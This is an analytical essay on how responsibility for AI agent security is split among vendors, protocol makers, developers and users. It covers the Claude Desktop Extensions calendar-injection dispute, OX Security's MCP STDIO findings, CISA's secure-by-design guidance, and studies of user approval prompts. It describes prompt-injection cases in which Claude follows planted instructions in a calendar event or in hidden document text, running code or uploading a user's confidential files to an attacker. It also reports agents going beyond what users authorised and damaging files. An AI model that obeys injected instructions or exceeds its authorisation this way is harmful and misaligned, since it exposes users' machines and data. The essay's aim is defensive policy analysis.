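A dispute over Claude Desktop Extensions in February 2026 involved all of these moves. An extension is an MCP server packaged so that a user can install it with one click from Anthropic's marketplace. It looks much like a browser extension but, unlike one, runs outside a sandbox. On 9 February the browser-security company LayerX published *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. Remote code execution means that an attacker can run programs of their choice on someone else's computer.

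LayerX's researchers installed a Google Calendar connector and an extension that can run commands. They then created a calendar event containing instructions, neither hidden nor disguised, to download and run some code. They asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". A human assistant would probably have looked for clashing appointments. Claude passed the instructions to the extension, which ran the code without a confirmation prompt.

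LayerX reported that the flaw affected more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, and rated it 10 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale. LayerX had told Anthropic about the flaw, but Anthropic "decided not to fix it at this time".

Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, told Infosecurity Magazine that he had assigned the 10.0 score himself (*New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*). LayerX called the attack "zero-click", but the victim has to ask Claude to deal with the calendar. If an assessor counts that request as an action by the victim and keeps every other input at its most severe value, the version 3.0 formula gives 9.6, which is still critical.

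The number of users exposed is harder to judge. The security company Geordie AI pointed out that Claude Desktop cannot execute code in its default installation. A user is exposed only after enabling both the calendar connector and a tool that runs commands. LayerX did not estimate how many of the 10,000 had done so, and the number may be much smaller. Geordie AI also said the extensions have the privileges of the user's account, whereas LayerX said they have full system privileges. The difference may be small on a home computer whose owner is its administrator, but users of company laptops often have fewer rights.

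Anthropic did not dispute the demonstration, but told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model" because users choose which local servers to run and what permissions to give them. Its spokesperson Jennifer Martinez added that the victim must have intentionally installed the tools and given them permission to run without prompts. She advised the same caution as with any third-party software. She said in CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) that "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices" and the system's existing controls.

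This is an unusual use of "security boundary", which ordinarily means a line that the vendor promises to enforce. If the user's configuration is the boundary, an attacker who stays within the permissions the user has granted has not crossed it. This position is consistent, and it suits a developer who installs a command-running tool knowing what it does, but it suits one-click installation much less well. Geordie AI thought the packaging introduced no fundamentally new vulnerability, but its technical advisory warned that the packaging makes extensions easy to accumulate without a security review. It added that selling extensions through a marketplace may lead people to assume that someone has vetted them.

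Of the experts CSO Online interviewed, Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai and used to be a director of AI at Meta, came closest to Anthropic's view. He said that autonomous agents are meant to chain actions together, so talk of declining to fix this "misses the point". He thought companies should control which extensions their staff install, as they would with any privileged software. But even he thought Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries.

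Steven Eric Fisher, who was a director of cybersecurity at Walmart until August 2025, blamed both the design and the slow pace of standards. He said desktop AI tools don't manage identities and privileges as a mature operating system does, and a company's security staff can't add those controls from outside. He compared their efforts to putting ropes around a wrestling ring, which does nothing about what happens inside. But he also thought that without a common standard, Anthropic could only produce its own patchwork.

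Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC blamed the problem on a young software company entering a field it did not understand, and rejected the idea that it came with autonomous agents. Paz offered some support for this, saying that the rival products Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet ask for permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. LayerX sells browser security, so a comparison that favours agents confined to a browser suits its business, but anyone with the products could check the difference he described.

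Rock Lambros, who heads the security firm RockCyber, made what seems the most damaging point. Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code, so it could hardly argue that agents simply work this way. That sandbox blocks network access by default and, by Anthropic's account, cut permission prompts by 84%, which suggests that the safer design was also less annoying to use. The comparison has a limit, since a tool built solely to run commands on the user's computer would be of little use if a sandbox cut it off from that computer. But Lambros's other complaint still holds, because the software could ask for confirmation when a command comes from a calendar entry. Lambros also held customers responsible, saying that every company using agents should ask whether it restricted these combinations before switching the agents on.

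Paz expected a fix to take weeks and a full redesign. In May 2026, Anthropic instead said it had moved local MCP servers in its newer product, Cowork, out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the real one. It said the servers were harder to audit inside the virtual machine, updates broke them, and some needed to reach programs on the real computer, such as databases. The change extended Anthropic's existing position on Claude Desktop to Cowork. Under that position, local servers count as "any software a user might choose to install" and administrators decide which to allow.

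The same article contains an awkward passage for that position. Explaining why Cowork needed stronger isolation than Claude Code, Anthropic wrote that a non-technical office worker shouldn't have to judge a complicated command. Where approval takes expertise the typical user lacks, it argued, administrators should set a boundary that is absolute and always on. That seems right, but an accountant who works for herself has no administrator. (The related dispute over MCP's way of starting local programs raises the same question one level down, between the protocol's maker and developers.)

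### Secure by design

In October 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an expanded edition of *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* with the FBI, the National Security Agency and partners from a dozen other countries. The document's first principle is that software makers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes. CISA wants makers to measure themselves by what happens to customers in practice rather than by their own effort. It explicitly applies the principle to AI systems, but says some of the detailed practices may need to change.

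CISA asks manufacturers to make products secure by default, with the important protections already on at no extra charge. This is partly because a few manufacturers can fix a default once, while millions of customers, often with no security staff, would each have to find the setting, understand it and change it. CISA would rather manufacturers offer no setting at all when they can build the secure choice into the product.

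CISA is especially critical of hardening guides, which tell customers how to make a product safer after buying it. Customers often don't know such a guide exists, and those who find it may lack the expertise to follow it. The advice may fail even when customers follow it, because its writers may not understand attackers well enough. A guide can also show attackers which features are weak. Anthropic's ten pieces of advice for Cowork users are a hardening guide in this sense, though a short and readable one.

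CISA proposes replacing hardening guides with loosening guides. The product starts out locked down, and the guide explains which restrictions a customer might lift and what each change would risk. The difference matters most for people who never read the guide, because they stay protected instead of exposed.

The default installation of Claude Desktop cannot execute code, so on that point Anthropic already ships the safer configuration, and the user loosens it. But CISA also wants a product to make customers "acutely aware" that they are raising their risk when they depart from a safe default. In the calendar case, a loosening guide would have to appear when the user adds the second tool and tell her plainly that anyone who can put an event in her calendar may now be able to run programs on her computer. Advice to treat extensions like other third-party software does not convey this risk,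 because the danger comes from combining the extensions, and neither extension has to be malicious.

After an attack, manufacturers sometimes explain that the victim had not enabled a feature or followed the guide. CISA asks them instead to work out whether the feature would have prevented the attack and, if so, to consider making it the default. That would remove much of the advantage a vendor gains from keeping the setting optional.

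The document is non-binding guidance, and about 300 firms had signed a voluntary pledge based on it by April 2025. That month, Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) reported the resignations of Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who had helped lead the programme. CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, told Cybersecurity Dive that the approach would "evolve" but that the agency remained committed to the principles. By May 2026, the agency was at its weakest after sweeping cuts to its staff and funding, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

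The principles have outlasted the programme to some extent. CISA co-wrote the 2026 guidance on agents that the Australian Signals Directorate published, and the agencies again call for safe defaults, including agents that stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. But they spread the work more widely than the 2023 document did, addressing advice on design mainly to developers, and advice on deployment and operation to vendors and the organisations that run agents. They tell those organisations to settle in their own policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risks. They also tell them to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out much of what vendors advertise.

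### What only the user knows

Vendors have a serious reply to CISA: security depends on surroundings they cannot see. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the same agent has different access and stakes on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone, and that a poorly configured tool or an exposed environment can undermine a well-trained model. A vendor doesn't know which of an accountant's folders holds a client's tax records, or whether an unfamiliar address belongs to a thief or to her new business partner. If it errs on the side of caution for everyone, it blocks a lot of legitimate work. CISA accepts part of this argument, since it leaves customers' senior executives to balance security against other business needs.

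The customer may not know the environment very well either. In Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Jason Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, tells his counterparts at other companies that an employee has probably already connected an agent to something without telling them. He warns that simply refusing requests leads employees to hide such use. This supports giving customers better controls and records, but it weakens the assumption that a company deliberately chose whatever configuration is on its laptops.

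The reply is strongest for decisions that depend on the customer's circumstances, such as which folders to connect, which colleagues may use the agent and how much harm a leak would do. It hardly applies to properties of the tools themselves. A vendor can see that a calendar may contain text from strangers and that another tool runs commands without knowing anything about the customer's office. Anthropic distributed both kinds of tool through its own products, so it could have made the software require the user's approval before passing text from one to the other, on any computer. Extensions from outside developers complicate this, because a developer might describe a tool inaccurately and a vendor cannot inspect every program that users find elsewhere. But the vendor is far better placed than the user to check the extensions in its own marketplace.

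## How a protocol's maker passes duties to developers

A protocol's maker is further from users than the vendor of a finished product, which at least designs the screens they see. Many of the people who depend on the maker's decisions have never heard of it. The accountant probably wouldn't know whether her assistant uses MCP. In 2026, Anthropic and the security company OX Security disagreed over who should guard against a dangerous feature of MCP, and most of that work was left to the developers who build on the protocol.

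### How a configuration becomes a command

Many MCP servers run on the same computer as the client, the application that uses them. The client starts the server program specified in its configuration, then exchanges text with it over standard input and output, the usual channels for passing text between programs. This arrangement is called the STDIO transport.

The security company Cantina traced the process through MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), the code that developers use to add MCP to their products. The SDK takes a command and its arguments from the configuration and passes them to the operating system to run. The new program inherits the client's privileges, so it can usually access the same files and passwords as the client.

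That is fine as long as the user or the developer wrote the configuration, but it is dangerous when an outsider can influence it. For example, a web application might let any visitor add a server on a settings page, or a coding agent might edit its own configuration file after reading a hostile web page. Whoever chooses the command can then run programs on the machine. The SDK also has no way to check whether a program is an MCP server without starting it, so if it isn't one, the command has already run by the time the client reports an error.

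### What OX Security found

Researchers at OX Security first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users supply the command. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, they assumed the fault lay in an adapter from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, then traced it to the official MCP code. They contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, and OX published its report on 15 April.

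OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* gives the headline totals, which measure different things. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author also promotes his own security tool, divides the downloads into 73 million for MCP's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. The last two projects are not Anthropic's. Downloads are a poor measure of exposure, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly and one installation can pull in several packages. The download total also includes applications that only start one built-in program, which no outsider can change.

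The server figures are more relevant. OX found 7,374 vulnerable public servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. The figure of 200,000 is an estimate of how many servers might be exposed in total. OX's best evidence is that it ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers. It also submitted a harmless test server to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine published it. bdtechtalks reported in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that GitHub rejected the submission and Cline did not respond.

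OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists twelve CVE numbers, all for products built on MCP rather than for the protocol or its SDKs. The table combines that list with the statuses OX gave in its announcement, some of which may have changed with later releases. "Reported" means OX told the maintainers but listed no fix.

| Product | CVE number | How an attacker supplies the command | Status according to OX |
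|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Configuration, after logging in | Patched in 1.83.7 |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Configuration, after open registration | Patched |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Altered network request | Patched on the official website |
| Letta | None | Altered network request, after logging in | Patched on the official website |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Way around a list of permitted programs | Warning added |
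| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Way around a list of permitted programs | Not given |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | Configuration, after logging in | Affected up to 4.10.0 |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Prompt injection | Reported |
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Configuration, or a hostile web page | Reported |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Configuration, without logging in | Reported |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Configuration, without logging in | Reported |
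| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Configuration, without logging in | Reported |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Network request | Reported |
| LangFlow | None | Configuration, without logging in | Acknowledged |

OX's lists differ only in Jaaz's number. The announcement gives Jaaz the same number as Bisheng, so its ten entries contain only nine different numbers. The advisory gives Jaaz a separate number, which is probably right because Jaaz and Bisheng are separate products.

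SecurityWeek's *'By Design' Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reported that OX's work had led to patches for more than ten high and critical vulnerabilities. But of the ten entries in OX's announcement, three were patched, one had a warning and six were only reported.

OX Security found 915 copies of LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, open to the internet, where anyone could take over the server without logging in. It told the maintainers on 11 January and, according to its report *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, got its first direct acknowledgement on 18 March, more than two months later.

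### What Anthropic said and what OX attributes to it

OX quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "expected". In a longer statement, which flyingpenguin reproduces from the OX report, Anthropic says that starting programs is an explicit part of how these servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default". Anthropic therefore defended the design as secure as well as intentional.

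In another statement, quoted by ITPro, Anthropic said it did not consider the report a valid vulnerability because changing the file requires the user's explicit permission. This seems to refer to coding agents such as Claude Code, where a model proposes a change to the configuration file and the user approves or refuses it. According to OX, every coding tool in which it found the problem, except Windsurf, required at least one click. However, Anthropic's reasoning doesn't apply to a web application with an open settings page, where nobody asks the server's owner for permission.

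The best-known part of Anthropic's supposed position is that developers must sanitise their input, meaning check or clean whatever outsiders supply. OX attributes this view to Anthropic in its FAQ, without quoting the company. Hackaday's *How Anthropic's Model Context Protocol Allows For Easy Remote Execution* (2026) then reported it as what Anthropic had said. The closest direct quotation is from LangChain, which told OX that it was the "responsibility of the application author to validate and sanitize inputs from untrusted sources".

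OX's paraphrase may still be fair. ITPro reports that Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO adapters and stress that developers are responsible for securing their code. The flyingpenguin post, published the same day as OX's report, already mentions the advice on caution, so Anthropic must have added it between 7 January and 15 April 2026. The update did not change the code.

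In the other replies that flyingpenguin reproduces, LangChain passed responsibility down the supply chain to application developers, while FastMCP pointed back up to the protocol, saying that its software starts a program "by design, per the MCP specification". Google called the behaviour in its Gemini-CLI coding tool a known issue and planned no fix in the near term.

### The protocol's published trust model

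Anthropic was no longer MCP's sole owner when OX contacted the company. Anthropic had donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, according to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, although OX still describes Anthropic as the maintainer. The project's SECURITY.md file sets out its trust model and lists behaviours that the project considers intentional and won't treat as vulnerabilities.

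According to the Model Context Protocol project's summary of that file, a client and server that communicate over STDIO may run with equivalent privileges on one computer, and the SDK does not defend either against the other. The maintainers reason that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", so defending the client against its messages would come too late. They therefore reject reports that one side can merely crash or stall the other. They add that STDIO "is not a sandbox", and that anyone who runs a server with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation.

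This is a coherent model for two programs that are already running, but OX's complaint concerns the earlier choice of which program to run. In the LangFlow case, a stranger told the client what to start, and neither the client nor any existing server was malicious. The summary mostly doesn't cover that choice. It allows reports of injection bugs and sandbox escapes caused by flaws in the specification or the official SDKs, but the parties disagree about whether such a flaw exists here.

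The maintainers have been open about the danger elsewhere. Cantina found the line "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution" in the notes of the maintainers' meeting on 31 March 2026. MCP also requires any client that offers one-click installation of local servers to show the user the exact command, identify it as potentially dangerous and get explicit approval. This rule protects the user installing the server, which the Claude Desktop Extensions dispute suggests someone should do. It does not stop a stranger from entering a command on a public settings page, because the stranger can also approve it.

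### Where the flaw lies

Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, gives the strongest defence of the protocol. STDIO is meant to start local programs, and software that does so has to get the program's name from somewhere. He places the bug in applications that let untrusted people supply that name. He calls this a realistic and serious pattern of failure in the products around MCP and thinks OX was "a little generous" in placing it at the protocol's core. His view has some support from how people treat programming languages. Most languages include a function that runs any command it receives, and when a website passes a visitor's text to that function, people generally blame the website.

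Smimite overstates his point that Anthropic's official SDK is absent from the list of affected products. He names the part of the SDK that developers use to write servers, but Cantina's excerpts show that the code that starts programs is in the client part. OX also lists MCP itself, among the reports that maintainers rejected.

OX replies that one change to the SDKs would protect everyone who builds on them. Its researchers told ITPro that "developers are not security engineers" and that nobody can expect tens of thousands of them to discover the same risk on their own. The products in the table support this, as do five CVE entries from other researchers in 2025 and 2026 that OX lists as having the same cause, including one for the code editor Cursor.

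Some of the changes OX proposed would work better than others. One is to put a list of permitted programs in the SDK. Flowise, a tool for building agents, already had such a list and also removed special characters from input, but OX got past both in one step by hiding its command in the arguments to a permitted program. OX and flyingpenguin treat this as proof that developers can't solve the problem alone. The bypass is also a problem for OX's own proposal, because the same list would be no stronger in the SDK. The bypass relied on general-purpose launchers, which many MCP servers need in order to start.

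Another proposal is to refuse arbitrary commands unless the developer turns on a setting with an alarming name. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told TechTalks that this would keep the protocol useful. Developers would at least learn of the danger while writing the code, and reviewers could search for the setting. But a product designed to let people add their own servers, such as Windsurf, would have to turn it on, so the setting would probably not have stopped an attack that edited Windsurf's configuration file. Cursor dealt with a similar attack by blocking its agent from writing to such files without approval, which only the editor's maker could do.

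The most protective proposal is to let applications start only programs that a developer has defined in advance. An outsider could choose from the list but not write a new command. This would close the hole in LangFlow but remove a feature that LangFlow offers on purpose. The protocol's defenders value this kind of flexibility, and TechTalks describes their aim as a universal standard that puts few limits on what developers can run. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, suspected that Anthropic's refusal to patch meant a fix would be hard to make without breaking things.

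### Who could avoid the harm most cheaply

One test for disputes like this is the "least-cost avoider" principle from law and economics, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi did much to develop. Under this principle, the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that gives them a reason to act. The calculation includes everyone's work to avoid the accident and any harm that still happens.

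Suppose that 200 projects use a protocol with a flaw of this kind (the figures are invented). The protocol's maker can change the SDK in 400 hours, but the change breaks existing code, so each project then needs 20 hours of repair. The total is 400 + 200 × 20 = 4,400 hours. If the maker does nothing, each project needs 40 hours to build its own defence. If 70% of them do so, the work takes 140 × 40 = 5,600 hours and leaves 60 projects exposed. Changing the SDK therefore takes less total work and protects more projects.

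Now suppose the change breaks more, and repairs take 40 hours per project. The upstream total rises to 400 + 200 × 40 = 8,400 hours, which is 2,800 more than leaving the work to developers. But leaving it to developers still leaves 60 projects exposed. Protecting them takes about 47 extra hours each, which is worthwhile if the harm from an average break-in would outweigh that much work.

| Who acts | Work per project | Total hours | Projects left exposed |
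|---|---|---|---|
| Maker, and all 200 projects adapt | 20 hours | 4,400 | 0 |
| 140 projects on their own | 40 hours | 5,600 | 60 |
| Maker, and all 200 projects adapt | 40 hours | 8,400 | 0 |
| Maker, but only 140 projects adapt | 40 hours | 6,000 | 60 |

The totals are equal when repairs take 26 hours. Between 26 and 38 hours, the upstream change costs more overall but less per protected project. Above 38 hours, it costs more both overall and per protected project, and the case for it depends on the value of protecting projects whose developers would otherwise do nothing.

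The last row shows the main problem with OX's claim that an upstream change would "instantly" protect every project downstream: a project gets the new SDK only when someone updates it. If the 60 neglected projects are not updated either, and each repair takes 40 hours, the maker's 400 hours of work achieve nothing. If each repair takes 20 hours, the upstream change is still worth making, because the same 140 projects would be safe after 3,200 hours of work rather than 5,600.

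Counting hours alone can also make neglect look efficient. If only 30% of projects acted, as in OX's announcement, the downstream option would take 2,400 hours, the fewest of any option, but leave 140 projects exposed. Even in the version most favourable to OX, the maker does 400 of the 4,400 hours and developers do the rest. A maker that weighs only those 400 hours against its own benefit may well decline a change that would save everyone else far more time.

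MCP's maintainers later showed that they can impose large changes when they want to. They released the protocol's biggest revision on 28 July 2026, and the four main SDKs supported it by the end of the first day, according to *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026). Quick support in the SDKs doesn't show how quickly neglected applications adopt the changes.

SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), summarising a report by the internet company Akamai, says the revision removed some risks from the protocol and made a stronger login standard mandatory. But clients now hold information that servers used to keep, and developers have to make sure that nobody has tampered with it. Kale, who builds agent systems on MCP, thinks it matters more that enforcement has moved from the protocol to developers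 and the machines they run.

For STDIO, the test divides responsibility between the developer and the maker. Only an application's developer knows whether strangers can reach its settings page, so closing that page is the developer's job, and it takes little work. The maker can most easily ensure that no developer exposes the launch function without realising what it does. A setting with an alarming name would do that with very little repair work, though it would protect less than a fixed list of programs. Anthropic's advice to use STDIO adapters "with caution" takes even less work, but it reaches only developers who read the security policy, and it doesn't tell them what to check. The Model Context Protocol project's security group lists the isolation of STDIO processes among the topics it shares with the group responsible for transports.

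## Whether users see, understand and can follow the warnings

Anthropic addressed its caution about STDIO adapters to developers, who have some reason to read a security policy. But vendors address most of their warnings about agents to users, who may never see a warning, may not understand it, or may have no practical way to follow it.

Five questions help in judging whether a warning can work in practice:

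1. Does the user see it where and when she makes the decision?
2. Does the vendor name the specific harm, such as a stranger getting her files?
3. Does the vendor tell her what to do?
4. Is she able to do it?
5. Do the default settings and the advertising agree with it?

Whether users see a warning, whether they understand it and whether they can follow it are practical tests, not the legal standard. A warning can easily pass some and fail others. A label reading "use with caution" may appear at the right moment but not tell the user what to do.

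### Claude Cowork at launch

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a "research preview", at first only for subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), presented the tool as a way for "anyone—not just developers" to work with Claude as programmers did in Claude Code. The announcement suggested having Claude sort and rename the files in a downloads folder, turn screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses, or draft a report from scattered notes.

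The warning came further down, under the heading "Stay in control". There Anthropic first reassured readers that they chose which folders Claude could see and that Claude would ask "before taking any significant actions". It then warned that Claude could delete files if instructed to, and that attackers might try to alter "Claude's plans" through content on the internet. For details it linked to a help page. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, quoted that page's four tips:

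- Avoid giving Claude access to sensitive local files, such as financial documents.
- Limit the Chrome extension to trusted sites.
- Extend Claude's default internet access only to trusted sites.
- Monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared two days after Cowork's launch. In its demonstration, the victim connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property files. She uploads a Word document disguised as a "skill", a set of instructions for a particular kind of task, and asks Claude to use it to analyse her files. The document contains hidden instructions in text too small and pale to see. Claude follows them and uploads a loan estimate, with financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account.

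Cowork blocked connections to most of the internet but not to Anthropic's servers, a gap that Johann Rehberger had already reported in Claude's chat product. Cowork never asked the victim for approval, although Anthropic had announced that it would ask before taking significant actions. PromptArmor used Haiku, a less capable Claude model, for this attack. In a separate test, it also got Opus 4.5 to disclose customer records.

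Even if the victim had read all four tips, limiting the Chrome extension would have made no difference, because she uploaded the document herself. She had not extended Claude's internet access either, and the attack used a connection that Anthropic allowed by default. Monitoring Claude would have been difficult, because the malicious upload appeared only inside a collapsed entry labelled "Running command". That entry contained a technical command sending data to Anthropic's own address, which most people would not expect a thief to use.

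The only advice that would have protected her was to keep confidential files out of the folder, and that conflicts with the uses Anthropic advertised. Expense records are financial documents, and many people's downloads folders contain bank statements and tax forms. A user who first moved every sensitive file out of the folder would already have done much of the sorting they wanted from Claude. PromptArmor raised the same objection to encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops.

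Willison thought it unfair to tell "regular non-programmer users" to watch for signs of prompt injection, but he credited Anthropic with being honest about the remaining risk. The warning fairly disclosed that some risk remained, but most of it was of little use as instructions.

The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* went further, arguing that people can learn to spot phishing but that ordinary people have no defence against these attacks. That is slightly too strong, since a user can refuse to give the agent any document from a stranger. But the accountant would then lose one of the main reasons to have an assistant.

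Besides warning users, Anthropic built protections into Cowork. Willison found that Cowork ran in a virtual machine and summarised web pages before the main model read them, partly to weaken any instructions the pages contained. Willison's second post, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026), described the default list of permitted domains as a protection against file theft.

According to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, Anthropic at first emphasised that users should monitor what the AI did, then confirmed that it planned to change the virtual machine. By May 2026 Anthropic had closed PromptArmor's route by rejecting requests that carried someone else's key, a fix that did not require users to notice or change anything. Anthropic had therefore asked users to look out for an attack that they could hardly see and that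 its own engineers could block.

### The help page ten months later

By November 2026 Anthropic had expanded the four tips into a long page. It kept the advice on sensitive files and suspicious actions almost word for word, but added much more explanation, including an example of a prompt injection in which an email tells Claude to transfer $1,000.

Some of the new advice is easier to follow. A user can create a separate folder for Claude and keep backups without knowing anything about security. Anthropic also partly answered Willison's objection by writing that users "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and should look instead for broader signs, such as Claude opening files they hadn't mentioned or going beyond the task. A non-programmer could notice those signs in some attacks. In PromptArmor's attack, however, Claude was reading files in the folder the victim had asked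 it to analyse.

Supervision has also become harder because Cowork can now run scheduled tasks while the user's computer is off. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can monitor these tasks in real time. It advises people to start with low-risk tasks, avoid sensitive data and check the results after each run, which may reveal a theft but cannot undo it. Few users who follow the advice about extending internet access would guess that the network permissions do not cover web search, web fetching or MCP connections.

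The table applies the five questions to both versions of the Cowork warning and to Microsoft's warning for its experimental Windows agent features.

| Question | Cowork, January 2026 | Cowork, November 2026 | Windows agent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen at the decision? | Low in the announcement, with a link to a help page | On a help page, with separate prompts before deleting files or opening apps | In a dialog when an administrator turns the feature on |
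| Specific harm? | Deleted files, and attackers changing "Claude's plans" | An unauthorised money transfer | Data theft and malware |
| Told what to do? | Four tips | Ten sections of advice | Read the page and understand the implications |
| Able to do it? | Can withhold files, but can rarely spot an injection | Can use a separate folder, but cannot watch scheduled tasks | Can leave the feature off, but may not be able to judge the risk |
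| Defaults and advertising agree? | Most connections blocked, but advertised for expenses and downloads | Deletion always needs approval, but many other actions do not | Off by default |

### Microsoft's and OpenAI's warnings

Microsoft does best at naming the harm in its warning and at setting defaults. However, an administrator who turns the feature on does so for everyone who uses the computer. On a shared machine, people whose files are at risk may not have seen the warning dialog.

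Microsoft's instructions also became weaker. In November 2025, Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* quoted Microsoft's advice to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications". A later version of Microsoft's page recommended reading the information and understanding the implications. Someone who had never heard of prompt injection could follow the earlier advice by leaving the feature off, but would have to read the information to follow the later advice.

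Microsoft improved the timing of one decision. At first, turning the feature on let agents read and change files in six common folders, including Documents, Desktop and Downloads. In a later preview, Windows began asking for consent when an agent requests access. Microsoft says users can always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it. The choice appears to apply to all six folders as a group, so a user could not give an agent access to Downloads while keeping Documents private.

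OpenAI shows more of its warnings just before the agent acts, such as the prompts its browser agent Atlas displays before purchases and emails. Its advice to use the agent while logged out is also clear enough to follow, but a logged-out agent cannot manage a user's inbox, which is one of the uses that attract people to such agents.

A well-timed prompt can still give the user too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises prompts that read "Allow this action?" without context, such as those in OpenAI's ChatGPT Actions, and concludes that users are "essentially guessing". An agent may also make important choices without prompting the user. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that Operator, an OpenAI browser agent, asked for confirmation before placing an order, but that participants were frustrated when it chose among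 several acceptable options without consulting them.

### How people respond to approval prompts

Researchers had reason to doubt approval prompts before agents became common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that people may see a permission request without understanding it, and that they pay less attention to repeated warnings. Privacy notices pose a similar problem, since each one may be manageable but together they take a lot of time.

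The 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts also appears in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. A high rate does not by itself prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe and a careful person would approve them too. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently do push back when asked about the work as a whole.

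To measure carelessness more directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the software in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

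Anthropic published this experiment while making auto mode the default, so poor results for human reviewers supported its case. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home. Each tester also saw only one dangerous prompt, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Even so, refusing only one clearly dangerous command in twenty is very poor, and a real attacker would try to make the command look harmless.

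Anthropic's help page advises Cowork users to switch to manual approval when a task involves sensitive files. The result suggests that switching could make the task less safe if they review prompts as the testers did. But a user who turns on manual approval for one important job probably pays more attention than a tester on her fiftieth prompt, and Anthropic accepted that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The advice therefore depends on users knowing whether they review prompts carefully.

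Users may not know when they have missed a defect in an AI agent's code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the visible checks. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

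Seeing a task fail made participants more alert, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is uncertain because it comes from only six people. If the pattern holds, a frightening message at installation would do little to keep users alert during a task the following week.

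Reviewers on real projects also seem to become less strict. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, and the changes under review did not get smaller. The study did not measure how many faults reviewers missed, so some may have correctly learned to trust a good agent.

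Many users respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had approved everything automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a command to run a script does not show what the script contains.

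### Whether ordinary users notice when an agent goes wrong

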